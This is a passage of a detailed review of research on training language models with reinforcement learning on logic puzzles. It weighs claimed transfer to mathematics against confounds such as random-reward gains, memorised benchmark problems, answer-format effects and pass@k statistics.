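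The 32-billion-parameter experiment compared a mixture of mathematics and code with the same mixture plus 17,000 logic problems, again at equal numbers of steps. Adding the logic problems barely changed the mathematics score on AIME 2024, which rose from 34.5% to 35.8%, less than half a problem. The score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose from 55.2% to 57.5%, or four or five questions out of about 200. The largest gain was on BBEH, from 18.5% to 28.6%, but some of the logic tasks came from that benchmark.

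In *Enigmata*, Chen, He and colleagues (2025) built generators and checkers for 36 puzzle tasks in seven categories. They report that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on these tasks beat OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini-high on puzzle tests and also did well in mathematics. But according to the project page, the model first learned from worked solutions to a balanced mix of mathematics and puzzle problems, and the reinforcement learning that followed also combined puzzles with mathematics, including problems from the AIME.

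If a model is trained on both puzzles and AIME problems and then improves on the AIME, the obvious explanation is the training on AIME problems. Its score alone can't show whether the puzzles helped, made no difference, or took up training time better used for more mathematics. Chen and colleagues' more modest statement, that the model learned puzzles with little harm to its mathematics, fits the design much better than a claim of transfer.

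Chen and colleagues also added the puzzle data to the training of Seed1.5-Thinking, a much larger ByteDance model with 200 billion parameters, of which it uses 20 billion for each token. They report that the addition improved results on the AIME of 2024 and 2025, on BeyondAIME (a harder test in the same style) and on GPQA Diamond. On the project page, they call this a "free lunch". The large model already trained on plenty of mathematics, so this experiment tests whether puzzles add to the benefit of mathematics training, which is more relevant to developers than whether puzzles can replace it. The benefit on AIME 2024 can't have been large, because Seed1.5-Thinking's published score there was 86.7%, which leaves only four problems to gain.

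*Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) corrected faults in some of the puzzles before reusing the collection. The crossword task, which contained invented filler letters, was removed. In two other tasks, the checker accepted only one stored solution even when others were valid. Training on those tasks therefore penalised some correct answers and partly discouraged sound reasoning. With 36 tasks in the mixture, a few faulty ones probably had a limited effect on the totals.

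### Seven games, singly and together

In *LogicPuzzleRL*, Wong, Deng and colleagues (2025) asked which puzzles help. They trained a separate model on each of seven games and another model on all seven. The games were Sudoku, nonograms (grids in which number clues reveal a picture), cryptarithms, magic squares, zebra puzzles (working out from clues who lives in which house, with which pet, and so on), graph connectivity, and knights and knaves. The reward covered form, correct intermediate steps and the final answer. The paper doesn't identify the base model or give the number of training puzzles, so the experiment is hard to repeat.

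The base model averaged 44.51% over seven mathematics tests, and the model trained on all the games averaged 48.17%. Six of the models trained on a single game also scored higher than the base model, by 0.4 points (Sudoku) to 2.3 points (nonograms). Training on zebra puzzles alone lowered the average to 43.95%.

An average over tests gives a 30-problem exam the same weight as one with 5,000 problems. The table therefore converts the all-games model's percentages into numbers of problems. For Gaokao, Minerva-MATH and OlympiadBench, it uses the set sizes that fit the reported percentages.

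| Test | Problems | Before | After | Change in problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 13.3% | 20.0% | +2 |
| AMC 2023 | 40 | 47.5% | 55.0% | +3 |
| Gaokao 2024 (Chinese university entrance) | 91 | 33.0% | 47.3% | +13 |
| Minerva-MATH | 272 | 26.5% | 24.3% | −6 |
| OlympiadBench | 675 | 32.6% | 31.9% | −5 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 92.3% | 91.6% | −10 |
| MATH | 5,000 | 66.3% | 67.3% | +46 |

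The AIME score rose from 13.33% to 20% because the model solved six problems instead of four. The three smallest tests account for more than all of the rise in the average, and the other four, taken together, fell slightly. Across all 7,427 problems, the model solved 43 more than before, a gain of 0.6 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.8 if the two sets of results were independent.

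The Gaokao result is the strongest, at about two standard errors, but with eight trained models and seven tests, a few results of that size will occur by chance. The 3.7-point rise in the average has a standard error of roughly 2.4 points, so it is suggestive at best. The 0.6-point fall for zebra puzzles is tiny compared with that error, so it is little reason to judge them harshly. Wong and colleagues' figures do not support a ranking of the games.

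Wong and colleagues also sorted the mathematics problems by difficulty. Scores rose most on problems of medium difficulty and stayed flat or dropped slightly on the easiest and hardest ones. They reason that systematic elimination helps with mid-level problems, whereas easy ones need only calculation and the hardest need special tricks. They may be right, but a model already solves most easy problems and almost no very hard ones, so nearly any improvement, including neater answers, would raise scores mainly on the mid-level problems.

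### What puzzle training does to code

All of these studies looked mainly for benefits to reasoning and mathematics, but Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, also looked for damage. They trained both versions of Qwen2.5-7B on puzzles, mathematics or code and tested each trained model in all three areas. The knights-and-knaves run used 5,400 puzzles and rewarded only correct answers, with no separate reward for format. HumanEval and MBPP, in the table below, require writing short Python programs, and Countdown requires combining given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target.

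| Test | Pretrained, before | Pretrained, after | Instruction-tuned, before | Instruction-tuned, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 56.4% | 68.4% | 69.0% | 73.2% |
| Countdown | 1.1% | 19.4% | 24.4% | 34.0% |
| HumanEval | 70.1% | 60.4% | 82.9% | 74.4% |
| MBPP | 64.8% | 51.8% | 62.8% | 62.8% |
| Zebra puzzles | 0.3% | 30.7% | 31.5% | 17.9% |

Mathematics scores improved and coding scores mostly fell. For the pretrained model, the MATH-500 gain and the MBPP loss are each about four standard errors. The instruction-tuned model gained only 4.2 points on MATH-500, about one and a half standard errors, and lost 8.5 points on HumanEval, nearly two standard errors. Coding scores don't have to fall, since the pretrained model's average coding score ended slightly above its starting point (71.4% versus 67.5%) when the training also included 2,400 grid puzzles.

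The AIME scores are best ignored because two of the paper's tables conflict. The pretrained model scored 10% before knights-and-knaves training. After training, its score is 20% in one table and 10% in the other, although the prompt format and the scores on every other test are the same in both.

Code training lowered the pretrained model's MATH-500 score from 56.4% to 50.8% but raised the instruction-tuned model's score from 69.0% to 72.0%. Li and colleagues examined the pretrained model's outputs and attributed the drop to the rigid format of the code data, which had led the model to present answers in ways that kept the grader from extracting them. This drop therefore partly reflects how the model presented its answers.

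Learning to format answers could also explain many of the gains. After code training, the pretrained model's score on zebra puzzles rose from 0.3% to 31.2%, slightly higher than after knights-and-knaves training. Writing Python is unlikely to teach a model to solve zebra puzzles better than practising a similar logic puzzle does. Since both kinds of training raised the score to about the same level, the model probably scored 0.3% at first because it was failing to produce answers the grader could parse.

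Li and colleagues measured this sensitivity by testing the same trained model with three templates, changing only the fixed text around each question. The instruction-tuned model had been trained on puzzles with DeepSeek-R1's template. It scored 73.2% on MATH-500 with that template, 1.8% with Qwen's, and 3.2% with a plain one.

This complicates before-and-after comparisons, because a model trained for hundreds of steps with a template has learned to follow it, while the untrained model first encounters it in the test. Even the starting scores depend on such choices. Liu and colleagues measured the pretrained 7B model at 64.6% on MATH-500, while Li and colleagues measured the same model at 56.4%. This 8.2-point difference is larger than the entire gain Liu and colleagues found on this test after training the same model on logic, and about two thirds of the gain Li and colleagues found after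 training on knights and knaves puzzles.

### From mathematics to logic

If mathematics and logic puzzles draw on a common skill, training on mathematics should also help with puzzles. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested this as a minor part of *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a study of how model size affects learning. They trained Qwen2.5 models of seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on more than 50,000 mathematics problems. They repeated each configuration three times, which accounts for variation between training runs far better than the puzzle studies did.

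Mathematics training improved results on GSM8K, MATH-500, AMC and AIME, none of which was in the training set. Outside mathematics, scores on HumanEval and on SuperGPQA, a test of graduate-level knowledge, barely rose. The larger models got worse on 200 zebra puzzles, and Tan and colleagues suggest that intensive mathematics training may damage other kinds of reasoning.

Li and colleagues drew a more optimistic conclusion, that mathematics training helps with puzzles. Their pretrained model improved from 0.3% to 21.5% on zebra puzzles after training on 10,000 problems from DeepScaleR, a collection of mathematics problems, but it too started near zero. The instruction-tuned model, which could already answer zebra puzzles, fell from 31.5% to 29.7% after the same training. On this point, the two studies' results agree more closely than their summaries suggest. The exception is knights and knaves,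 where the instruction-tuned model improved from 10.1% to 25.0%, a gain that the pretrained model's difficulties can't explain.

Li and colleagues class Countdown as mathematics, but it is also a procedurally generated task, and training on it caused the largest performance loss in their study. Training the pretrained model on 10,000 Countdown problems raised its MATH-500 score by 10.8 points but cut its HumanEval score from 70.1% to 23.8%, a loss in coding ability that mathematics benchmarks alone would have missed.

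### Do logic and mathematics share operations?

Several of these groups attribute their results to operations that logic and mathematics share, especially the elimination of cases. This explanation is reasonable. A solver of knights-and-knaves puzzles supposes that Zoey is a knight, finds a contradiction and discards the supposition. One can also check cases to prove that no square number leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. A whole number leaves a remainder of 0, 1 or 2, and its square then leaves 0, 1 or 1 respectively, so no square leaves 2. A model that learned to list cases more thoroughly and reliably would have an advantage in both fields.

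Some of the results fit. After knights-and-knaves training, the instruction-tuned model's score on Countdown, a task that involves trying combinations and rejecting those that fail, rose from 24.4% to 34.0%. Its score on knights and knaves also improved after mathematics training. Neither score started near zero.

The zebra puzzle results are a problem for the idea of a shared skill. These puzzles consist almost entirely of eliminating cases, so they should benefit most from such a skill, and training on them should transfer it most readily. But knights-and-knaves training lowered the instruction-tuned model's zebra score by nearly 14 points while its mathematics score went up. Mathematics training also lowered zebra scores in Tan and colleagues' larger models. In Wong and colleagues' set, zebra puzzles were the only game that did not raise the mathematics average, though the drop was too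 small to count for much.

Training on grid puzzles lowered the instruction-tuned model's Countdown score from 24.4% to 2.5%. Li and colleagues suspect overfitting to a fixed problem format, since the score first rose and then fell as training went on. A defender of the shared-skill view can fairly argue, along similar lines, that rigid answer formats hid the benefit. But if habits of format can remove 22 points from one score, they can add 12 to another, so the pretrained model's rise on MATH-500 is poor evidence that it got better at elimination.

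Allowing for these doubts, the gains on mathematics are smaller than the headline figures. They come mostly from pretrained models that any competent fine-tuning would have improved, and they shrink to a few points when the starting model can already answer questions. A shared skill could well account for some of what remains, but it does not explain why two deduction puzzles as similar as knights and knaves and zebra interfere with each other.

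## Random rewards and leaked test problems: scores that rise without better reasoning

Nearly all the puzzle experiments so far trained Qwen models, and their best-known gains came on MATH-500 and the AIME. Qwen models' scores on these benchmarks can rise substantially even when the training rewards are unrelated to the correct answers. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) rewarded a Qwen model's answers at random, and its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers.

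### Rewards decided by a coin toss

Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on the DeepScaleR collection of mathematics problems, varying only the reward rule. Alibaba had pretrained the model for mathematics, and it solved 49.4% of MATH-500 before the GRPO training.

| Reward rule | An answer earns 1 point if | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | it matches the known answer | +29.1 |
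| Majority vote | it matches the untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | +27.1 |
| Incorrect label | it matches a most common answer that is wrong | +24.1 |
| Random | it wins a coin toss | +21.4 |
| Format | it contains a filled-in answer box, right or wrong | +13.8 |

The gain from random rewards is about seven standard errors, so the choice of test questions can't explain it. Frequent rewards for right answers can't explain it either, even though a model that is often right will receive many of them. GRPO compares attempts with one another, so it also penalises those that go unrewarded. A right answer is as likely to go unrewarded as a wrong one, so on average the rewards favour neither. The probability of a reward hardly mattered, since the model eventually gained 15 to 20 points whether it was 70% or 0.1%.

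Llama models and the Allen Institute's OLMo models, by contrast, gained little from random rewards or got worse. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found the same contrast in *Mirage or Method?*, where random rewards raised the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B from 40.8% to 57.5% on MATH-500 but lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 32.5% to 26.8%. Correct rewards raised both, to 71.0% and 38.6%.

The age of the test also mattered. On AIME 2024, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points and correct rewards raised it by 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the model's training data, correct rewards clearly did best. The other reward rules changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, a gain of little more than one problem at most.

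### Completing problems from memory

The difference in scores between the two AIME exams suggests that the older problems were in the model's training data. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning or Memorization?* by giving models the first 60% of each problem and checking whether they completed the rest word for word. The table shows how often they did.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
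|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva-MATH | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems when given only 60% of the question, compared with 2.4% for Llama. In one example, Qwen2.5-7B received only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", supplied the rest of a question about powers of 2, and answered it correctly. Chance can't produce such completions this often, so the problems, often with their solutions, must have been in Qwen's pretraining data.

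The middle column is the most relevant to the puzzle studies, because *SynLogic* and *Can One Domain Help Others?* both started from Qwen2.5-7B. Wu, Zhang and colleagues found similar memorisation in the newer Qwen3 series.

Although the model seems to have known many of the answers already, it started at only 49.4%, partly because of how the questions were formatted. Wu, Zhang and colleagues found that Alibaba's official chat template sharply lowered the pretrained Qwen models' scores. Much of the apparent gain from training brought the model back to what it could already score without the template. In a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the researchers who ran the coin-toss experiment report that an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt, without any training.

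That is almost as much as random rewards achieved. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat the untrained model with better prompting.

### Fresh arithmetic

Wu, Zhang and colleagues then wrote a generator, RandomCalculation, to produce test problems that no model could have memorised. It builds arithmetic expressions of 1 to 20 steps from whole numbers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 five-step expressions and tested it on 300 others, and did the same with ten-step expressions.

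The answers often run to many decimal places, so a reward for exact matches would almost never pay out. For a model's answer $a$ and the true answer $b$, the correct reward was instead

$$r = 1 - 0.5\,\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\,\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right),$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the true answer is 8,586, an answer that is off by 0.1 earns 0.95, and one that is off by 100 still earns 0.49.

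With correct rewards, the model improved steadily, and its average reward eventually passed the untrained model's best of 16 attempts. With random rewards, training was unstable and brought at most small gains, which faded as the expressions got longer. When only wrong answers earned the reward, performance collapsed.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues tested whether the gains came from leaked test problems or unusually strong mathematical ability. They reasoned that if ability were the cause, random rewards should also raise scores on a clean test. They concluded that leakage was responsible.

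But a model can be good at competition mathematics without being good at long decimal arithmetic, where the untrained model's accuracy fell as the number of steps grew. If random rewards help only on tasks a model already does well, they would fail on ten-step expressions even without leaked test problems. The experiment does show that correct rewards taught the model something on a generated task, at least for new problems of the same type.

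### Looking for recall inside the network

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memory retrieval in the network itself, using a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that Shao and colleagues had trained with spurious rewards. They first measured perplexity, which is low when a model assigns high probability to a text. As training with incorrect rewards went on, the model assigned higher probability to the MATH-500 answers but lower probability to the full text of problem and answer. In Llama and OLMo, both probabilities fell. The Qwen pattern is consistent with a model retrieving stored answers while its general command of language decays.

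Next, they copied the trained model's internal activity into the untrained model one layer at a time and measured how much of the trained model's accuracy this reproduced. The results pointed to layers 18 to 20. When they restored the original weights in those layers, accuracy on a set of supposedly leaked MATH-500 problems fell from 98% to 86%. The untrained model scored 78% on the same set, so the change undid 12 of the 20 points gained. Accuracy on LiveMathBench stayed at 70%.

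They also built a detector that reads activity in layer 19 and dampens 50 neurons when a problem appears to trigger recall. It fired on 79 of the 128 MATH-500 problems that the model had newly learned to solve, and the model then failed 19 of them. It never fired on the 30 AIME 2025 problems or the 100 from LiveMathBench.

This is good evidence that recall contributes to the gain, but it doesn't establish how much. The intervention reversed 15% of the new successes. The other 85% remained, either because the dampening was too weak or because they had another cause. Yan and colleagues also counted every problem that went from wrong to right as leaked, which would include problems the model could already solve but had answered in the wrong format.

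Yan and colleagues treated Minerva-MATH as contaminated, and restoring the original layers lowered accuracy on it from 88% to 72%. Yet in the completion test, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could finish only one of the benchmark's 272 problems. Either that test misses some kinds of leakage, or these layers do more than retrieve leaked answers.

### Writing code without running it

Shao and colleagues proposed instead that training makes the model use one of its existing methods more often. Before training, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 answers contained Python code, although the model could not run the code and wrote out a predicted output. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. After training with random rewards, the share containing code reached 95.6%.

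If accuracy with code and accuracy without it had each stayed the same, that shift alone would have raised the score from 49.4% to about 59%, which accounts for roughly half of the observed gain. The estimate is rough, because the model may have been writing code mainly for problems suited to code. Shao and colleagues provide more convincing evidence from an intervention. When they made every answer begin with a sentence announcing a solution in Python, the score rose to 64.4% without training. The same sentence lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%.

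Code can't explain all of the gains, though. When answers containing Python earned no reward, the format reward stopped helping, but the incorrect-label reward still produced its full gain on MATH-500.

By contrast, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B was less accurate when it wrote code (39.9%) than when it did not (61.5%), and it wrote code in 92.2% of its answers. Problems on which it switched from code to ordinary language accounted for 93.9% of its gain. Puzzle training gives a model little reason to write Python, so it could raise this model's mathematics score by leading it to write less code, and the score alone would not show whether this had happened.

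### Clipping and confidence

In their revised paper, Shao and colleagues use clipping to explain how a random reward can push a model in any direction at all. Clipping is the cap that GRPO puts on how much a token's probability can change in one update. With a typical cap of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6 before the cap blocks further increases. A token with a probability of 0.85 would have to reach 1.02 to hit the cap, which is impossible, so the cap never blocks its increases. Over many random updates, the model drifts towards whatever it was already likely to write, whether that is Python or a memorised answer. Clipping would therefore complement recall and habit, which don't explain this drift.

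When Shao and colleagues removed the effect of clipping in three ways, random rewards no longer produced a dependable gain. Some unclipped runs still improved and others got worse, apparently by chance. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the comparison and found almost the opposite, with unclipped runs often improving and clipped ones sometimes declining. Clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens in their runs, and they calculated that the ordinary training signal is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

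That ratio is less decisive than it looks, because a small bias that always points the same way accumulates over hundreds of steps, while the ordinary signal from random rewards changes direction each time and averages out to zero. The unclipped runs that improved are better evidence against the clipping explanation, but a handful of runs isn't enough to settle the question, since both groups saw large differences between runs.

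A related idea is that training helps by making the model less random, so that it gives its most likely answer more often. Wu, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to be more confident in its own answers, with no outside reward, and it reached 70.8% on MATH-500, almost the same as with correct rewards. The same method lowered its BBH score from 45.2% to 37.5%. Whether more confidence raises or lowers a score depends on how often the model's most likely answer is right. But random rewards can raise scores without making the model less random, since Chen and colleagues' unclipped runs improved while the model's outputs became more varied.

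### Strong models and clean tests

Chen and colleagues think random rewards can work on any task that a model already does fairly well, whether or not the test problems leaked. They gave random rewards to a Llama model that had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, and its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not make similar gains. The Llama result shows that the effect isn't unique to Qwen, but it doesn't rule out leakage, since they acknowledge that both the original Llama model and DeepSeek-R1 show signs of contamination on MATH-500.

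Chen and colleagues' mathematical account also explains less than they suggest. Suppose that $n$ of $G$ attempts at a problem are right. With correct rewards, the right attempts together receive $n(G-n)/G$ more reward than the group average would give them. Chen and colleagues show that random rewards remove all of this advantage on average. With 12 right attempts out of 16, for example, the average advantage falls from 3 to 0. The formula helps to explain why training is steadier for strong models, because the random variation shrinks once most attempts are right, but it doesn't explain why their scores go up.

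Wu, Wang and colleagues ran a better test of the idea. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on SynLogic puzzles and tested them on KOR-Bench, a set of reasoning tasks designed to need as little prior knowledge as possible. One part of KOR-Bench, called Operation, showed no sign of leakage because neither model could complete any of its problems from the opening. The table includes two harder tests for comparison.

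| Model and test | Before | Random rewards | Format rewards | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, KOR-Bench Operation | 27.2% | 53.6% | 37.2% | 82.4% |
| Llama, KOR-Bench Operation | 60.4% | 69.2% | 68.8% | 76.0% |
| Qwen, SynLogic | 1.5% | 10.2% | 1.5% | 42.6% |
| Llama, SynLogic | 0.8% | 0% | 0.8% | 21.0% |
| Qwen, BBH | 45.2% | 32.7% | 44.4% | 62.7% |
| Llama, BBH | 38.6% | 32.1% | 36.4% | 49.1% |

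The Operation scores differ by multiples of 0.4 points, which suggests the test has 250 questions. With that many questions, Qwen's 26.4-point gain from random rewards is about six standard errors, and Llama's 8.8-point gain is about two. Random rewards can therefore raise scores on a clean test, so leakage can't be the only explanation for such gains.

It is less certain whether strength on the task is the right alternative. Wu, Wang and colleagues measure strength by pass@k, and class Qwen as strong on Operation, where it started at 27.2%, but weak on BBH, where it started at 45.2%. Many BBH questions can be guessed, which may explain some of that mismatch. Format could also explain part of the Operation gain, since rewarding format alone raised Qwen's score by 10 points.

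In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty rewards and concluded that the dispute remains open, partly because the experiments used different prompts, models and clipping settings. The explanations can also all be true at once, with each one's contribution varying by model and test.

### What this means for puzzle experiments

If a Qwen model's MATH-500 score rises by ten points after it is trained on puzzles, the rise is no evidence that the model learned anything from the puzzles, because random rewards can produce a larger gain. The same applies to gains on any older benchmark that the model has memorised.

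The starting score deserves just as much suspicion. Wu, Wang and colleagues found that training Qwen2.5-7B with random rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 16.7 points, to 57.5%. But Liu and colleagues had measured 64.6% for the same model before any fine-tuning, about 7 points above that final score.

Concerns about random rewards and leaked test problems apply more to some of the earlier puzzle results than to others. *SynLogic* reported mathematics gains for pretrained Qwen2.5 models on tests that Qwen2.5-7B can partly recite. *Logic-RL* also tested on old AIME problems, but it began with an instruction-tuned model, and Wu, Zhang and colleagues found that spurious rewards gave the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B only marginal gains. In Reasoning Gym's mathematics experiment, Qwen made a large gain and Llama a small one. Random rewards produce a similar split, but it would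 also arise if Qwen had simply learned more from the same problems.

Correct rewards do matter in some cases. In the table above, puzzle training with correct rewards raised both models' BBH scores by more than 10 points, while random and format rewards lowered them. Neither learning the answer format nor a peculiarity of Qwen can explain that difference. Some SynLogic puzzles came from BBH, so the gain may come from practice on familiar task types, but the models needed correct rewards to get it. Similarly, a gain on a leaked benchmark is hard to interpret, but the leak doesn't prove that the gain came from recall.

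A transfer study could separate these possibilities with a few additions:

- Random-reward and format-only runs on the same puzzles. Whatever correct rewards add beyond these must come from information about the answers. Random runs vary so much that each needs several seeds.
- At least two model families with different pretraining data.
- Benchmarks newer than the base model, or freshly generated ones, together with a completion test on any older benchmark.
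- A starting score measured with the best prompt available, including worked examples.
- A second reading of the same outputs by a program that accepts answers in any clear form.

The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends the first of these as a routine diagnostic. Two experiments described later include versions of it, one on generated logic and one on questions about fictional people. Supervised fine-tuning has no reward to randomise, but training on puzzles paired with the wrong solutions would serve a similar purpose.

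Using a second model family is simple but rare. Gupta and Joshi's review includes 46 studies that trained a model. Of these, 44 used a Qwen model, and many of the results come from mathematics.

Scoring the same outputs again with a different answer-reading program is the control that takes the least compute, because it needs no further training. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) applied it to four 7-billion-parameter models that other groups had trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning. On multiple-choice tests outside mathematics, the training appeared to raise scores by an average of 22.5 points when answers were extracted with programs from public code. Many of those programs look first for a boxed answer, and the models often wrote theirs in an ordinary sentence before the training. When Lyu rescored the same outputs with a program that accepts both formats, the gain shrank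 to 4.0 points. A 32-billion-parameter model trained with a different recipe kept almost all of its gain, so the size of this effect has to be measured for each model.

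## Grid puzzles and olympiad problems: does the range of solvable problems grow?

The puzzle experiments of 2025 mostly judged Qwen models on single attempts, which can't separate new abilities from more reliable use of old ones. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) instead trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on four kinds of grid puzzle and gave it 32 attempts at each of 100 olympiad problems. The model solved 16% of the problems at least once before the training and 36% afterwards.

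### From four puzzles to olympiad mathematics

The starting model, OLMo3-7B-Instruct-SFT, had learned to follow instructions by imitation but had not been trained with reinforcement learning. The puzzles were Bridges (linking numbered islands), Pattern (nonograms), Undead (placing monsters among mirrors so that the right number is visible from each edge) and Galaxies (dividing a grid into symmetrical regions). The experiment added no mathematics problems, unlike Enigmata, which trained on both mathematics and puzzles.

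The model solved none of the test puzzles at first, so RLVR would have had almost no successes to reward. Maniparambil and colleagues therefore began with supervised fine-tuning on correct puzzle solutions written by DeepSeek Reasoner, a much stronger model. After this fine-tuning, the model solved between 22.5% and 45% of the test puzzles, depending on the type. They then ran two versions of RLVR. Both used GSPO, a relative of GRPO that was more stable on answers of up to 28,000 tokens, and both gave partial credit for partly correct grids.

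The second version added a bonus for unusual correct solutions. For each correct attempt, the training program finds the 100 tokens that a frozen copy of the supervised model considers least likely and averages their negative log-probabilities into a score $s$. If $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of that score among the correct attempts at the same puzzle, the bonus is

$$0.1 \times \frac{s-\mu}{\sigma},$$

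capped at 0.2 in either direction. An unusual correct solution can gain 0.2 and a conventional one can lose as much, while wrong answers get no bonus.

The table shows the results on OlymMATH-Hard, the harder half of a set of olympiad problems, and on AIME 2025.

| Stage | OlymMATH-Hard, pass@1 | OlymMATH-Hard, pass@32 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.5% | 16.0% | 9.4% | 34.0% |
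| After puzzle SFT | 2.7% | 23.0% | 27.0% | 73.1% |
| After ordinary RLVR | 2.8% | 29.0% | 29.6% | 75.4% |
| After RLVR with the bonus | 3.2% | 36.0% | 28.5% | 76.7% |

On other tests, RLVR added less. Pass@32 on 123 problems from HMMT, a competition run by Harvard and MIT students, was 46.3% after SFT and 49.6% after RLVR with the bonus, a difference of four problems. *OMEGA* (2025) introduced generated mathematics problems that test whether a model can solve harder versions of known problems, combine skills, or find a new strategy. The model trained with the bonus scored 54.5% on the harder versions, compared with 48.5% after SFT. It scored 4 points higher than the SFT model on combining skills and 2 points higher on finding new strategies, where ordinary RLVR scored a point lower than SFT.

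### The dispute over what reinforcement learning adds

Maniparambil and colleagues present the rise in pass@32 as a sign that the model can solve a wider range of problems. Many researchers doubt that RLVR widens this range, because it can only reinforce solutions the model already produces.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known paper to question whether training widens the range of problems a model can solve. Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others. The success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) rose from 10.2% to 28.3%, but the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell from 69.1% to 63.9%, a loss of about 43 problems. On AIME 2024, another trained model solved 19 problems, all among the 23 that its base model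 could solve. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes existing solutions more frequent and adds no new ones.

One reply is that the base model may be guessing. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt as successful only if its reasoning was also correct. By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with RLVR outscored its base model at every $k$ up to 1,024. But an 8-billion-parameter model judged the reasoning and may have made mistakes. Yue and colleagues had also checked for guessing by reading solutions. Of the 25 hardest GSM8K problems that the base model solved, it solved 24 with sound reasoning at least once.

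Chen Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, questioned Yue and colleagues' statistics. In four of the comparisons they had used, the base model did overtake the trained one, at between 25 and 74 attempts, but the difference was too small to rule out chance in three of them and borderline in the fourth. Yang then tested four other trained models on 1,060 new competition problems. The two with 1.5 billion parameters clearly fell behind their base model at large $k$, but the two with 7 billion did not. The losses came from the 2% to 3% of problems on which a trained model gave the same wrong answer repeatedly.

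*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) counted the problems gained and lost through training separately, because a pass@k curve shows only the net change. One model it tested was ProRL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model whose developers had argued that unusually long training extends the range of problems a model can solve. With up to 16,384 attempts at each of about 3,400 questions, ProRL's second version solved 48 that the base model never solved, but failed to solve 175 that the base model could. On a graph-colouring task from Reasoning Gym, training raised the first version's single-attempt accuracy from 12% to 96%, but both it and the base model reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a few other Reasoning Gym tasks, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model at the largest number of attempts tested.

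Clearer exceptions have appeared since. *AuXSpec* (2026) describes a 27-billion-parameter model trained to write formal specifications of programs, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with reinforcement learning. Given 256 attempts at each of about 300 problems, the model solved 33 after reinforcement learning that it had not solved before, and failed on one that it had. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) may explain when this happens. In its controlled experiment, reinforcement learning raised pass@128 by as much as 42%, but only when the tasks were slightly harder than those in pretraining. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports that RLVR makes some previously unsolvable problems solvable, but that losses on other problems increasingly cancel the gain as training continues.

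So RLVR can extend what a model solves, but in mathematics the extension is usually small and often comes with larger losses. The 32 attempts in the puzzle study are too few to show otherwise. In Chen Yang's own training runs, the base model overtook the RLVR models only at about 200 attempts, so Yue and colleagues would expect an RLVR model to lead at 32. Pass@32 can also rise a lot when a model solves a problem more often that it could already solve occasionally. If its success rate per attempt goes from 1% to 2%, the chance of at least one success in 32 attempts goes from 28% to 48%.

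The spread of correct attempts across problems does favour Maniparambil and colleagues. If RLVR had only made existing solutions more frequent, pass@1 should have risen more than pass@32. Instead, the number of correct attempts barely changed, from 86 out of 3,200 for the SFT model to 104 for the bonus model, while the number of problems solved at least once rose from 23 to 36.

### Nine kinds of reasoning step

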